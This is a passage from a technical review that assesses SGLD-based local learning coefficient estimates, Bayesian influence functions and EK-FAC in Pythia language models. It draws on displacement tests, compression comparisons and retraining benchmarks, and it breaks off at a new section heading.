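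Rounding can also add noise to the losses. A language model computes a score for each possible next token, and a score of 20 in bfloat16 can change only in steps of 0.125. If the rounding error is treated as random, its standard deviation is about 0.036. If two tokens' losses each have a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws and a true correlation of 0.9, rounding errors of that size would reduce the measured correlation to about 0.6. Longer chains would not correct this, because every draw has the same kind of error.

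## How far sampling chains travel in a one-billion-parameter model

Repeating an estimate with a new seed or step size doesn't show where in weight space the chain went. Ji and colleagues measured this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They recorded how far SGLD moved the weights, checked whether the altered model still made the same predictions, and compared the estimates with a circuit they had identified without sampling. All three researchers work at the University of California, Los Angeles, and were not part of the group that developed the method, so their preprint is one of the few outside checks at this scale.

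### The task and the region of preserved predictions

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position in the text separately. Ji and colleagues treat each head and each MLP as a component, for a total of 144. A head has about 2.1 million weights and an MLP about 33.6 million. The study covers all 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers released, from the random initial weights to training step 143,000.

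In the bracket-matching task, the model reads a string of nested brackets of four types, up to 16 deep. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the one that closes the most recent bracket still open. The main batch has 128 strings, which contain 5,475 such positions. Pythia-1B learned about brackets only from ordinary text and code, and its final checkpoint ranks the correct bracket first at 59.5 per cent of these positions.

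Ji and colleagues switched components off and traced what they pass on, and found 26 that carry out the bracket matching. To test this circuit, they removed the directions in its early components that encode which brackets are open. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. The sampled estimates can be checked against this circuit because it was found independently of them.

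They also defined a region around each checkpoint in which they count the predictions as preserved. Inside it, the altered model's predictions diverge from the original's by at most 0.02 nats (the unit of the loss), the loss changes by at most 0.1, and accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half the root mean square of its entries. Other limits could have been chosen, but the SGLD chains exceeded these by so much that the exact values hardly matter.

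### Noise moves the weights by several times their own size

Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on four heads, one MLP and the whole model at each of four checkpoints, with two chains for each of the 24 conditions. They used a localization strength of 100, an inverse temperature of either 636 (the $n/\log n$ rule for 5,475 positions) or 1,700, and 160 steps on minibatches of eight strings. They describe these as the settings of the developers' software library. An older copy of the documentation for Timaeus' *devinterp.optim* package lists different defaults, a step size of 0.01 and no localization, so calling the settings "standard" is imprecise.

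| Run | Step size | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Median end displacement, in typical weights | Median divergence of predictions | Whole model's loss, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1.379 |
| Library settings | $10^{-5}$ | 636 | 100 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Library settings | $10^{-5}$ | 1,700 | 100 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Library settings | $10^{-4}$ | 636 | 100 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
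| Library settings | $10^{-4}$ | 1,700 | 100 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
| The authors' own sweep | $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 1.77 | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| Very strong pull | $10^{-7}$ | – | $10^{6}$ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

At the library settings, none of the 48 chains ended inside the region. At a step size of $10^{-5}$, the median displacement was 2.96 times the typical weight, so noise made up about 90 per cent of the squared size of a sampled weight matrix.

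The distance follows from the update rule alone.

1. Each step adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sqrt\epsilon$, which is 0.0032 at a step size of $10^{-5}$.
2. The variances of independent noise add up, so after $s$ steps the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\epsilon s}$. For 160 steps, that is 0.04.
3. The pull removes a fraction $\epsilon\gamma/2$ of the displacement at each step, here 0.0005. It needs about 2,000 steps to have its full effect, and after 160 steps it has shortened the distance by only 4 per cent.
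4. The measured displacements imply a typical weight of about 0.013 in these conditions, and 0.038 is about three times that.

The same calculation for a step size of $10^{-4}$ predicts a distance of 6.89 typical weights, and the measured value was 6.88. Raising the inverse temperature from 636 to 1,700 changed neither distance. The loss therefore had almost no influence on how far an average weight moved, and the chain was close to a random walk.

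Longer chains would travel further. In a direction where the loss is flat, a chain at $\gamma=100$ settles at a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma=0.1$, nearly eight times the size of a typical weight. Stopping early can make the estimate too low, because the chain has not yet spread out in the directions it is supposed to measure. Ji and colleagues derive the expected estimate for a short chain that starts at an exact minimum of a quadratic loss. At the library settings, their formula gives 0.18 for a direction of curvature 1, where exact sampling would give 0.43. For a curvature of 0.01 it gives 0.0024 instead of 0.030. These estimates are too low by factors of about 2.4 and 12.

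The loss had even less influence in their own sweep, where the gradient's contribution to a step was typically about a hundred-thousandth of the noise. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss averaged 10.562 along the chain, up from 1.379 at the start. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's 50,304 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Without the gradient term, the chain's average loss was 11.594. Ji and colleagues therefore describe the sweep's results as responses to a perturbation, not as local learning coefficients.

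A stronger pull keeps the chain close but makes its draws uninformative. A settled chain spreads to $1/\sqrt\gamma$, so limiting the spread to 0.05 of the weights' typical size requires a $\gamma$ of about 700,000, which is 7,000 times the library value. At that strength the gradient is negligible, and the draws are Gaussian noise around the trained weights. Ji and colleagues conclude that no pull strength makes such a chain both local and informative, and that researchers have to restrict the draws to the region directly.

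Leaving the region does not prove a sampling error, because a perfect sampler could leave it too. The LLC estimate is $n\beta$ times the average excess loss, and inside the region the loss can rise by at most 0.1, so at $n\beta=636$ no estimate from inside it can exceed 64. If a head with 2.1 million weights has a true LLC of 1,000, and the volume law holds at that scale, a perfect sampler would find an average excess loss of about 1.6, well outside the region. An estimate from outside the region is still a problem for anyone studying the trained model, because it is based on models that behave very differently. The clearer evidence of bad sampling is that the chains ran for 160 steps when they needed thousands.

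### Negative estimates

The LLC estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the library settings. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, the median was −172 at $n\beta=636$ and −544 at $n\beta=1{,}700$, so in both cases the average loss along the chain was about 0.3 below the loss at the trained weights. The theory of off-centre minima predicts these negative estimates. At a step size of $10^{-4}$, the chains for the MLP and the whole model diverged.

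A chain can scramble the weights and still lower the loss because the noise is spread over millions of directions, while the gradient always pushes in much the same one. In the runs at $n\beta=1{,}700$ and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the median gradient contribution was 0.0014 times as long as the noise. But if a head's noise is spread evenly over 2.1 million directions, only about 1/1,450 of its length falls along the gradient, so the gradient's push in that direction is about twice the noise. That push adds up from step to step while the noise partly cancels, so the chain was in effect fine-tuning the model on the batch.

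The choice of loss made this easy, because a model can reduce it a lot by no longer predicting opening brackets, without getting better at matching. The loss is computed only at positions where a closing bracket comes next, but an opening bracket would also have been legal at 89 per cent of those positions, and 77 per cent of the final model's errors are opening brackets. Pythia-1B was trained on all the tokens of ordinary text, so there is no reason to expect its checkpoints to be near a minimum of the bracket loss. Six of the 24 conditions also used the random initial weights, which aren't near a minimum of any useful loss. Negative estimates might be less common on the loss the model was trained on, but the preprint does not test this.

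People who use these samplers know about this failure. The appendix of *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists it as a pitfall in which a chain spends much of its time performing better than the starting weights, so the sampler is training the model. It attributes this to a weak pull combined with a high inverse temperature and a small step size, which fits Ji and colleagues' runs well. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* also rejects settings if successive losses are strongly correlated. That rule, together with the usual checks on the loss, would have excluded the 160-step chains. The negative estimates therefore show what happens at untuned settings and are weaker evidence about carefully tuned ones.

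### What the sweep's rankings preserve

The sweep produced 49,588 estimates, covering two versions of the task and each component, each layer and the whole model at every checkpoint. Ji and colleagues averaged the loss over all the steps of each chain, including the burn-in. They checked this choice by recomputing the estimates from the last 60 draws alone.

The order of the components was nearly the same in both versions, with a median rank correlation of 0.994 at checkpoints with complete data, where 1 means an identical order. But the values differed substantially. Among estimates above 0.1, the version based on the last 60 draws was larger by a median factor of 1.89. The loss was still rising during those draws in 90.5 per cent of the 20,654 component–checkpoint pairs compared.

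A chain that had settled would give a factor close to 1. If the loss rises in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk in a quadratic valley, its average over the last 60 of 160 steps is about 1.6 times its average over the whole chain. The observed factor was 1.89, so the loss rose faster than proportionally. These chains therefore have no stable value to estimate, and a researcher could raise or lower the "LLC" just by changing the chain length.

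The rankings agree, but this is an easy test because both versions use the same chains and share 60 of their draws. In a more informative comparison, Ji and colleagues ranked the components at 12 checkpoints on synthetic brackets and on brackets in natural text. Between the two kinds of text, the SGLD rankings had a median correlation of 0.89, while rankings by the effect of removing each component had a correlation of only 0.35. The SGLD ranking stayed almost the same when the components that mattered changed, so it may reflect properties of the weights more than their role in the task. For instance, noise of a fixed size disturbs a component with small weights more than one with large weights.

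Across the 154 checkpoints, the whole-model estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the model's own loss. Noise damages the model so badly at every checkpoint that the loss always ends up at about 9 or 10. Subtracting the starting loss from this nearly constant number gives a curve that rises whenever the model improves. A reader could mistake the curve for complexity growing during training, but it is mostly the training loss turned upside down. A constant final loss accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the four-bracket version over all checkpoints, but only 49 per cent from step 2,000 onward, so something else also affects the later part of the curve.

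Part of what the SGLD estimates measure may be useful, because they followed the broad course of the model's development, although they did not show when it happened. Ji and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple readout of the model's internal activations, to recover how far back the most recent open bracket is. The SGLD estimates of individual components rose as this information formed during training, with a median rank correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.60 after they removed the trend over time and 0.46 after they controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 or less.

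### Measuring inside the region

Ji and colleagues used Gaussian displacements instead of SGLD. They displaced one component at a time, scaled the displacements to the typical weight size in each matrix, and used only those that fell inside the region. They measured loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. At every checkpoint, they took 256 displacements for each of the 26 circuit components and seven others.

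| Width of the draws, in typical weights | Component–checkpoint pairs with every draw inside the region | Median gap between the actual loss and its quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 17.9% | 9.8% |

The loss near the checkpoint is therefore very nearly a parabola in every sampled direction, and the Fisher matrix describes it almost completely. The SGLD chains at the library settings moved about seven times further than the widest draws in the table.

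Weighting each Gaussian draw by $e^{-n\beta K}$, where $K$ is its loss, turns the draws into draws from a posterior. This works only while the weights are fairly equal, and 55 per cent of the settings passed the checks. In all of those, the posterior was almost the same as the Gaussian, and the estimate was close to $n\beta/\gamma$ times half the Fisher trace, which is the sum of the curvatures.

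For higher inverse temperatures, they computed the spectrum of the Fisher matrix, which gives the number of directions with each curvature. A head's full matrix would have more than four trillion entries, so they multiplied it by random vectors without writing it out. With the spectrum, they could evaluate the quadratic formula at any temperature. If a component had a clear divide between curved and flat directions, the estimate would rise with $n\beta/\gamma$ and then level off at the LLC once it included all the curved directions.

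Pythia-1B showed no plateau. Between $10^4$ and $10^6$, each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ multiplied the median estimate by about 4, and the next two increases multiplied it by 6.7 and 8.4. The curvatures run continuously down to about $10^{-9}$, so there are always more directions to count. For the first head in the first layer, the final checkpoint's Fisher trace and the median shape of the spectrum give estimates of roughly 5, 150 and 2,300 at ratios of $10^2$, $10^4$ and $10^6$. None of these has a better claim than the others to be *the* coefficient of that head. (The units here are typical weights, so the ratios are not directly comparable with the library's $\gamma$.)

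This matters because the case for the LLC over simpler measures of sharpness is that it counts directions and detects shapes flatter than a parabola. The evidence from inside the region suggests that the count depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The fourth-order part of the loss also contributed only 0.032 per cent of the estimate when $n\beta/\gamma$ was $10^4$. The sweep's SGLD estimates had a median correlation of 0.50 with the fourth-order part, but −0.07 with the Fisher trace. So SGLD estimates in this model reflect how steeply the loss climbs far from the checkpoint, and Ji and colleagues found that this was mostly a trend shared by all components.

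### Chains with an exact correction

They also ran Langevin chains with a Metropolis correction, as in MALA. They sampled both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation for every combination of seven components, six checkpoints, three widths and five inverse temperatures, giving 630 pairs of posteriors. Each posterior got four chains with 1,024 warm-up steps and 1,024 draws, using full-batch gradients.

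In 405 of the 630 pairs, the loss passed the convergence test for both versions, with $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. Only 329 pairs passed for every recorded quantity. The failures were concentrated at inverse temperatures of $10^5$ and above, where the sampler has to take small steps because of the steepest directions and so moves too slowly along the flatter ones. The MLP chains with the widest draws also left the region.

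The pattern of failures is more worrying than their number. The chains converged at the narrower widths and at inverse temperatures up to $10^4$, but there the estimate only rose in proportion to $n\beta$. The data had not yet narrowed the draws, so the chains were sampling the Gaussian and recovering its average loss. At higher inverse temperatures, where the posterior should contract and the estimate should begin to count directions, the chains did not converge. Even a corrected sampler with exact gradients, working on one component at a time, didn't reach the regime in which the estimator has its theoretical meaning.

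A second set of corrected chains covered all 144 components at the final checkpoint, at an inverse temperature of 1,000 and a width of 0.1. Each step proposed a point that kept 44 per cent of the current displacement and replaced the rest with fresh noise. All the chains passed the same kind of test, though some had to be extended first. The resulting ranking of components correlated with the ranking by Fisher trace at 0.997 on synthetic brackets and 0.999 on natural text. In a smaller panel of 18 components, doubling the inverse temperature multiplied the estimates by 1.95. Estimates in this regime measure the Fisher trace, which is faster to compute directly.

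Corrected chains at these settings do measure one quantity reliably, which is local curvature. When Ji and colleagues let all eight heads of the first layer vary together, the estimate was 3.90, less than the 4.14 total of the eight separate estimates. The theory predicts such a deficit if the heads constrain the same outputs, and the gap was more than five times a conservative bound on its sampling error.

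### Agreement with the effect of removing a component

A useful geometric estimate should be high for components that the model depends on. Ji and colleagues tested this by ablating each component (setting its output to zero) and ranking the components by how much the model's predictions changed. They compared this ranking with the one from the corrected chains at the final checkpoint.

| Components and prior | Synthetic brackets | Natural text |
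|---|---|---|
| All 144, width relative to typical weight | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 128 heads only, same width | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| All 144, same absolute width for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On synthetic brackets the agreement was moderate (0.64), and it held within the heads as well as between heads and MLPs. On natural text it nearly vanished (0.16). The natural-text figure is less certain because the sample had only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 synthetic ones, and the authors had not identified a circuit there.

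The last row comes from a control that gave every weight the same absolute noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Agreement rose on both kinds of text. The control changed both the relative weighting of the directions and the size of the perturbation, so it doesn't show which change raised agreement. Either way, the result depends on the units used to measure distance between weights, as does an LLC estimate at finite temperature, though the true LLC does not.

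Ji and colleagues also tracked the components during training. Changes in a component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, after controlling for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was still 0.50 when each component's trace was paired with the median component's ablation effect, so most of it reflects a trend shared by the whole model.

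Changes in the count of directions at high inverse temperature were more specific to each component, correlating at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median one. In the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions the data already constrained, which a count doesn't measure. This weakens the case for using the LLC to detect when a capability forms, because a detector should track the circuit components.

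A simpler quantity, the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's output slightly up or down, correlated much more strongly with ablation changes, at 0.97. That is not surprising, since ablation scales the same output to zero. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for this curvature, the Fisher trace added almost nothing.

### Preconditioning, tuning and longer chains

The study is a single preprint on one model and one synthetic task, and its displacement tests cover 24 conditions with chains of 160 steps. It also did not test preconditioned SGLD. Ji and colleagues describe the update in their sweep as unpreconditioned and list no preconditioner for the runs at the library settings. The developers' recent work, including Wang and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 9B, uses SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, so the failures in Pythia-1B may not apply to it.

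Preconditioning alone would probably not keep the chain local, though. It changes how fast each weight moves, but where the loss is flat, how far the chain settles from its starting point depends only on $\gamma$, provided that the preconditioner rescales the pull toward that point along with the noise. The studies are therefore best compared by how far the noise and the pull alone would move a weight at each study's settings.

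| Study | Step size | $\gamma$ | Steps | Drift by the end of the chain | Drift once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, library settings | $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 160 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| Ji and colleagues, sweep of one head | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.012 | 160 | 0.063 | 9.1 |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* | $10^{-6}$ | 200 | 6,000 | 0.059 | 0.071 |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | $10^{-7}$ | 50,000 | 3,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

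These figures use the nominal step sizes. The Gemma chains have a far stronger pull and enough steps to settle. They drift by 0.0045, about a third of the typical weight in Ji and colleagues' test conditions. Gemma's typical weight may differ, but if it is similar, the Gemma chains move much less than the ones that failed in Pythia-1B. They could still move far enough to change the predictions. When Ji and colleagues displaced a single component by 0.4 typical weights, all of the draws stayed inside the region in only 18 per cent of cases, and moving many components at once would have a larger effect. Measuring the displacement and the change in predictions along the Gemma chains would resolve this with only a few extra evaluations.

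Raising the inverse temperature along with the pull would in principle keep the chain local without making the loss irrelevant. For example, multiplying the library values of both $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ by 7,000 preserves the balance between loss and pull and keeps the draws near the checkpoint. The step size has to shrink by the same factor to keep the chain stable, but the chain doesn't need more steps, because the stronger pull makes up for the smaller steps. However, minibatch noise inflates the variance of the draws by an amount proportional to $\epsilon(n\beta)^2$, which becomes 7,000 times larger. Gradients from the full dataset would avoid this error, and Ji and colleagues' corrected chains used them on their small batch of brackets, but a language model's training set is far too large for that.

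Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) describe LLC estimation as "more of an art than a science" on the page for their software library, *DevInterp*, and warn that making it reliable takes time. They do not appear to have published a reply to the Pythia-1B results. A good reply would present chains in the same model that stay close to the checkpoint, converge, and give an estimate that the Fisher trace does not already provide.

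## Checks against compression, other influence methods and retrained models

Estimates from a chain that stops too early can still rank checkpoints or training examples usefully. To check this, researchers compare the estimates with quantities they can measure without a sampler, such as how far the network can be compressed. If many nearby weight settings work as well as the trained one, the network should still work when its weights are stored less precisely. Researchers can measure how much precision it needs by rounding the weights and recomputing the loss.

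Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) with compression by rounding in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They work at Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the project, and several of them developed the LLC estimator. Rounding doesn't depend on the sampler, but the same people chose both measures.

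### From description length to rounding

The argument starts from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that lets a sender transmit a dataset in the fewest bits, including the bits that describe the model. Urdshals and colleagues extend the principle to singular models with a code that transmits the model first and then the data.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of models, spaced so that every possible model is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of one on the list.
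2. Each listed model gets a codeword. Its length is the logarithm of the total volume of weight space divided by the volume of settings that give nearly the same predictions, so a model that many settings implement has a short codeword.
3. For $n$ examples, the best tolerance is about $1/n$. A coarser list makes the data longer to encode, and a finer one lengthens the codewords for no gain.
4. By the volume law, the volume at tolerance $1/n$ shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$, so describing the model costs about $\lambda\log n$.

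A regular model adds $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ to the code length whatever the data. The proof assumes that the model can represent the data distribution exactly and that the examples are independent. Language models don't meet the first assumption, and they meet the second only if each context-length chunk of text counts as a separate example.

A less formal argument leads from there to rounding. Rounding $d$ weights to a grid with gap $h$ moves the trained setting somewhere inside a small cube of volume $h^d$. If the cube may have no more volume than the low-loss region, which is about $\varepsilon^\lambda$, the number of bits per weight at which the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ is

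$$b^* \approx \frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

However, a cube can be small enough in volume and still not fit in the low-loss region. Suppose the loss is $u^2$ and a second weight $v$ has no effect, so the LLC is 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the volume rule allows a gap of 0.1 between rounded values. Rounding can then shift $u$ by 0.05 and raise the loss by 0.0025, which is 25 times the tolerance. The rule gives the right average precision only if precision can differ by direction, and ordinary rounding uses the same precision for every weight.

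### Compressing the Pythia models

At each checkpoint, Urdshals and colleagues rounded all the weights to a grid with $n_q$ intervals, using the range that kept the loss lowest. They then looked for the smallest $n_q$ that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This limit is generous, since it allows the geometric mean probability of the correct token to fall by about 40 per cent. They also tried several other ways of damaging the model.

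| Change to the model | Relation to the LLC estimate across checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Rounding, range chosen to minimise the loss | Critical $n_q$ rises linearly over selected checkpoints ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more) |
| Rounding, range set by the largest weight | Critical $n_q$ rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Low-rank approximation of matrices in some layers | Mostly harder to compress as the LLC rises; flat late in training for Pythia-6.9B |
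| Noise proportional to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Equal noise on every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Curves too irregular to compare |

The equal-noise test most closely resembles what plain SGLD does in flat directions, and it gave one of the least clear results. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in weight size during training complicate the test.

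Urdshals and colleagues fitted only the stretches of training where the relation was linear, so the $R^2$ of 0.98 doesn't cover the other checkpoints. They also excluded everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable there. A straight line fits smooth rising curves easily. For example, a line through the square roots of the whole numbers from 4 to 10 has an $R^2$ of 0.996. The formula makes the number of bits, $\log_2 n_q$, linear in the LLC, but the fits they describe are for $n_q$ itself. The two relations are hard to tell apart over a short range.

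Training time is the more serious problem. For most of the models, both the LLC estimate and the critical $n_q$ rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting $n_q$ against the training step gives similar curves. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would therefore do well on this test. A sharper test would compare networks of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, that differ in some other way, such as their learning rate. The Pythia experiments can't make that comparison because they follow one training run for each size.

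The estimates are also far too small for the formula, which predicts $\lambda/d$ bits per weight at a tolerance of 0.5. An estimate of 500 for Pythia-6.9B would give 0.00000007 bits per weight, but even a grid with three values needs more than one bit per weight. This mismatch alone doesn't refute the estimate, because the formula drops a constant that matters at such a large tolerance. But Urdshals and colleagues themselves list "unrealistic values for large networks" among the method's problems, since their estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

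Estimates in the hundreds also mean that the sampler reached losses far above the checkpoint's. The inverse temperature was 30, so an estimate of 150 means that the draws had an average loss 5 above the checkpoint's, ten times the limit in the rounding test. For a checkpoint with a loss of 2.5, a chain that reduced the model to uniform guessing would give an estimate of about 250, and a lower checkpoint loss would give a higher estimate. Ji and colleagues found nearly this behaviour in their Pythia-1B sweep. Later checkpoints are also harder to round, so even a sampler that badly degraded every checkpoint could produce estimates that correlate strongly with compressibility.

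### Sampler settings across model sizes

Urdshals and colleagues used the RMSProp version of SGLD with four chains, $\gamma=300$ and $n\beta=30$ for every model, but reduced the step size by a factor of more than 300 from the smallest model to the largest. The last column below shows how much of its final variance a chain reaches in a flat direction, calculated from the nominal step sizes.

| Pythia model | Step size | Steps per chain | Variance reached |
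|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | $10^{-3}$ | 200 | 100% |
| 31M and 70M | $3\times10^{-4}$ | 200 | 100% |
| 160M and 410M | $10^{-4}$ | 200 | nearly 100% |
| 1B and 1.4B | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 100 | 59% |
| 2.8B | $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 26% |
| 6.9B | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | 9% |

Preconditioning lengthens the steps for some weights, so these percentages are rough. Still, the chains in the largest models probably stopped well before they had spread out, and the estimates for models of different sizes aren't comparable. Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model, because they hypothesize that the settings affect all of those checkpoints in the same way.

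### What Bayesian and classical influence scores share

Bayesian influence scores can be compared with the older classical influence function, which estimates how a quantity of interest changes when one training example gets slightly more weight and the weights that minimise the total training loss shift in response. If $g_i$ is the gradient of that example's loss, $g_\phi$ the gradient of the quantity of interest and $H$ the Hessian of the total loss, all evaluated at the original minimum, the change per unit of added weight is $-g_\phi^\top H^{-1}g_i$. To make a neural network's Hessian invertible, researchers add a damping term, replacing $H$ with $H+\gamma I$.

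Kreer and colleagues show that the BIF contains this damped score (with $\beta=1$ here for simplicity).

1. If the loss near the trained weights is roughly quadratic, the localized posterior is a Gaussian with covariance $C=(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$.
2. For a small displacement, each loss changes by a gradient term plus a curvature term.
3. The covariance of the two gradient terms is $g_\phi^\top C g_i$. With a minus sign, this is the damped classical score.
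4. The covariance of the two curvature terms is $\frac12\mathrm{tr}(H_\phi C H_i C)$, where $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of the two losses. The classical score leaves it out.

In the one-weight example used earlier to show a sign error, the covariance of −0.001 is the sum of −0.006 from the gradients and +0.005 from the curvatures. Negating the covariance gives a BIF of 0.001, and negating the gradient part gives a classical score of 0.006. The two agree in sign, but the classical score is six times as large.

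When the pull outweighs the loss, the gradient part reduces to a dot product of the two gradients. Researchers also use this dot product on its own as an attribution method called GradSim, which takes little compute.

### EK-FAC as a comparison

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the classical score practical to compute. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix and ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix still has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block by combining two matrices of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. The approximate block can then be inverted by inverting these two smaller matrices. The eigenvalue correction keeps the directions that the two matrices give but measures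 the curvature along each one again.

More data won't remove the errors that come from this structure, and EK-FAC's correction may not help much either. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested how well several such methods find training text relevant to grammatical phenomena. EK-FAC did only marginally better than the same approximation without the correction.

Kreer and colleagues, some of whom are at Timaeus, compared EK-FAC with the BIF on Inception-v1, an image classifier. In three of the four examples they show, the two methods ranked the same training image as the most influential, but they sometimes gave an influence opposite signs. For a photograph of a lemon, the BIF scores implied that more pictures of oranges would help, while the EK-FAC scores implied that they would hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be true at different resolutions, because oranges teach the network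 about fruit in general but make the two fruits harder to tell apart. The disagreement still matters to someone deciding whether to remove the oranges, because that decision depends mainly on the sign.

The language-model comparison was less encouraging. Kreer and colleagues used the BIF and EK-FAC, with Pythia-2.8B as the model, to score 400 training sequences for their influence on a passage in which an assistant describes its objective function. The sequences ranked highest by each method were not easy to interpret, and those ranked highest by the BIF mostly shared common tokens with the passage, such as full stops. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with identical settings sometimes gave different results. Scores between single tokens were easier to interpret, linking "She" with "elle" and "3" with "three".

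EK-FAC isn't a ground truth, so agreement with it is only a modest test of the BIF. To leading order the BIF equals the damped score that EK-FAC approximates, so the two can agree even where that score is a poor guide to retraining from scratch. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) adds that influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response, not the effect of retraining without an example. This response is how the trained model would shift if an example's weight changed while a penalty kept the model near its current predictions and weights.

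### Predicting the losses of retrained models

Retraining avoids that problem because its outcome doesn't depend on any approximation of the loss landscape. Kreer and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet-9, an image classifier with just under two million weights, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small labelled photographs.

They computed influence scores from one trained network, then trained 100 new networks on random subsets of the data. To predict a new network's loss on a test image, they added up the scores of the images that network was trained on. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 a useless one. They used all 10,000 test images, repeated the procedure with five random seeds, and reported the mean and its standard error.

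When the set of candidate training images was large, EK-FAC scored slightly higher than the BIF, but the difference was within the margin of error. The BIF scored higher with smaller sets. Both did better than GradSim and TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients. Scores differed substantially between seeds, but the methods scored similarly within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the real effect of individual examples.

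Some of that variation comes from a retrained network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the examples, rather than from the data (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026). Fixing both removes this noise, but the resulting score describes only one training run, and its rankings may not carry over to another seed.

Kreer and colleagues also varied the sampler's settings on the image classifier, with $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000. With 100 burn-in steps, the LDS was stable at every setting where the loss along the chain had levelled off. This is better evidence of robustness than Baker and colleagues gave for their susceptibilities. But the ratio $\gamma/n\beta$ varies by a factor of 3,000 across this grid, so the chains were sampling very different distributions. If the LDS hardly changes over such a range, it may be too insensitive to show whether the covariances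 estimated at any one setting are accurate.

Two details of the design complicate the result. Kreer and colleagues computed the scores from a network trained for eight epochs but trained the retrained networks for only one, so the scores had to predict the results of a different training recipe. The LDS is usually defined by correlating predicted and actual losses across training subsets for each test image, but the formula printed in their paper correlates them across test images for each subset. If the code follows the printed formula, a method could score well by separating hard test images from easy ones, without identifying which training images matter.

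A rank correlation doesn't detect errors of scale. Random errors in the covariances would lower it, so a high correlation is good evidence that a sampler gets the order roughly right.

Kreer and colleagues also ran the retraining test on a language model, Pythia-14M. They fine-tuned the existing model for one epoch on English Wikipedia text rather than training it from scratch. They used 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 sequences and predicted the model's loss on 256 other sequences.

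| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

All three scores are low. A rank correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in ranks, and one of 0.22 for about 5 per cent. The BIF score was also the best from a wide search over sampler settings, which were compared by how well they matched the retraining results. A researcher working on a frontier model wouldn't have retraining results to tune against.

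The BIF scored only about half as high as GradSim. At these settings $\gamma/n\beta$ is 62.5, so the pull dominates in every direction with curvature below that value, and exact sampling should give scores close to a gradient dot product. Sampling noise is one likely cause of the gap. If the chains recorded every step, their 1,200 draws are equivalent to about 60 independent ones at the nominal step size, so a correlation near zero has an error of 0.13. The BIF chains also moved only the attention weights. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling practice and expect better samplers to close it.

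They didn't run the test on larger language models because retraining them would have taken too much computation. Instead, they compared how much computation the methods needed. The best retraining evidence for the BIF therefore comes from a small image classifier. Their only retraining result for a language model comes from one with 14 million parameters, where the simplest baseline did better than the BIF.

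*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that any influence score built in the standard way describes an infinitesimal change in the weight of an existing example, so it can miss effects of larger changes. Removing half of a dataset, as in the Pythia test, is a much larger change than that.

### Detecting when circuits form

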